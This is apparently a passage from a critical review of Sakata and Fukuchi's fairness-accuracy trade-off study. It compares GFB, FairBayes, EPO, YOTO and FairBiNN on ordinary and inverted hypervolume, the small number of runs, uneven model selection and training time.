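A method's bad results don't affect its ordinary hypervolume if it also has good ones. Sakata and Fukuchi also report an inverted hypervolume, whose rectangles start from the best corner (the ideal point), so lower scores are better. Suppose curve A from the earlier example had a third point with an accuracy of 0.70 and a gap of 0.18. Its ordinary hypervolume would not change, because A1 dominates the new point, but its inverted hypervolume would rise from 0.032 to 0.054. GFB had the lowest average inverted hypervolume on all four datasets. On UTKFace, FairBiNN's was about two and a half times as high as GFB's, so some of its settings gave poor results even though its best ones were excellent.

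Five runs are too few to settle the closer comparisons. On COMPAS, GFB's average lead over FairBayes was 0.057, but its median lead was only 0.002, so a few runs produced most of the average lead. The paper describes GFB as consistently better than EPO on CelebA, but GFB's average lead there, 0.047, is well below the first quartile of 0.069. With five runs and the usual definition of quartiles, this is possible only if EPO clearly beat GFB in at least one run.

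Model selection also favoured GFB and FairBayes, because the researchers kept the version of each with the highest hypervolume on validation data but kept the versions of EPO and YOTO with the lowest loss. Selecting every method by hypervolume would have been fairer, though they explain that this would have taken much more computation for YOTO.

GFB's practical advantage is clearer. On CelebA, it took about 2,980 seconds to train once, and changing the trade-off then took about 0.05 seconds. EPO took about 4,580 seconds for each new trade-off. FairBayes took about 1,780 seconds to train and was just as quick to adjust.

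FairBayes had a lower average hypervolume than EPO on three of the four datasets. This does not necessarily contradict Cruz and Hardt, because Sakata and Fukuchi measured demographic parity instead of equalized odds, used photographs for two of the datasets, and did not unprocess the competing models. Unprocessing EPO's and FairBiNN's models and then adjusting their thresholds would show whether their lead over FairBayes came from better scores or from a better use of the same scores.
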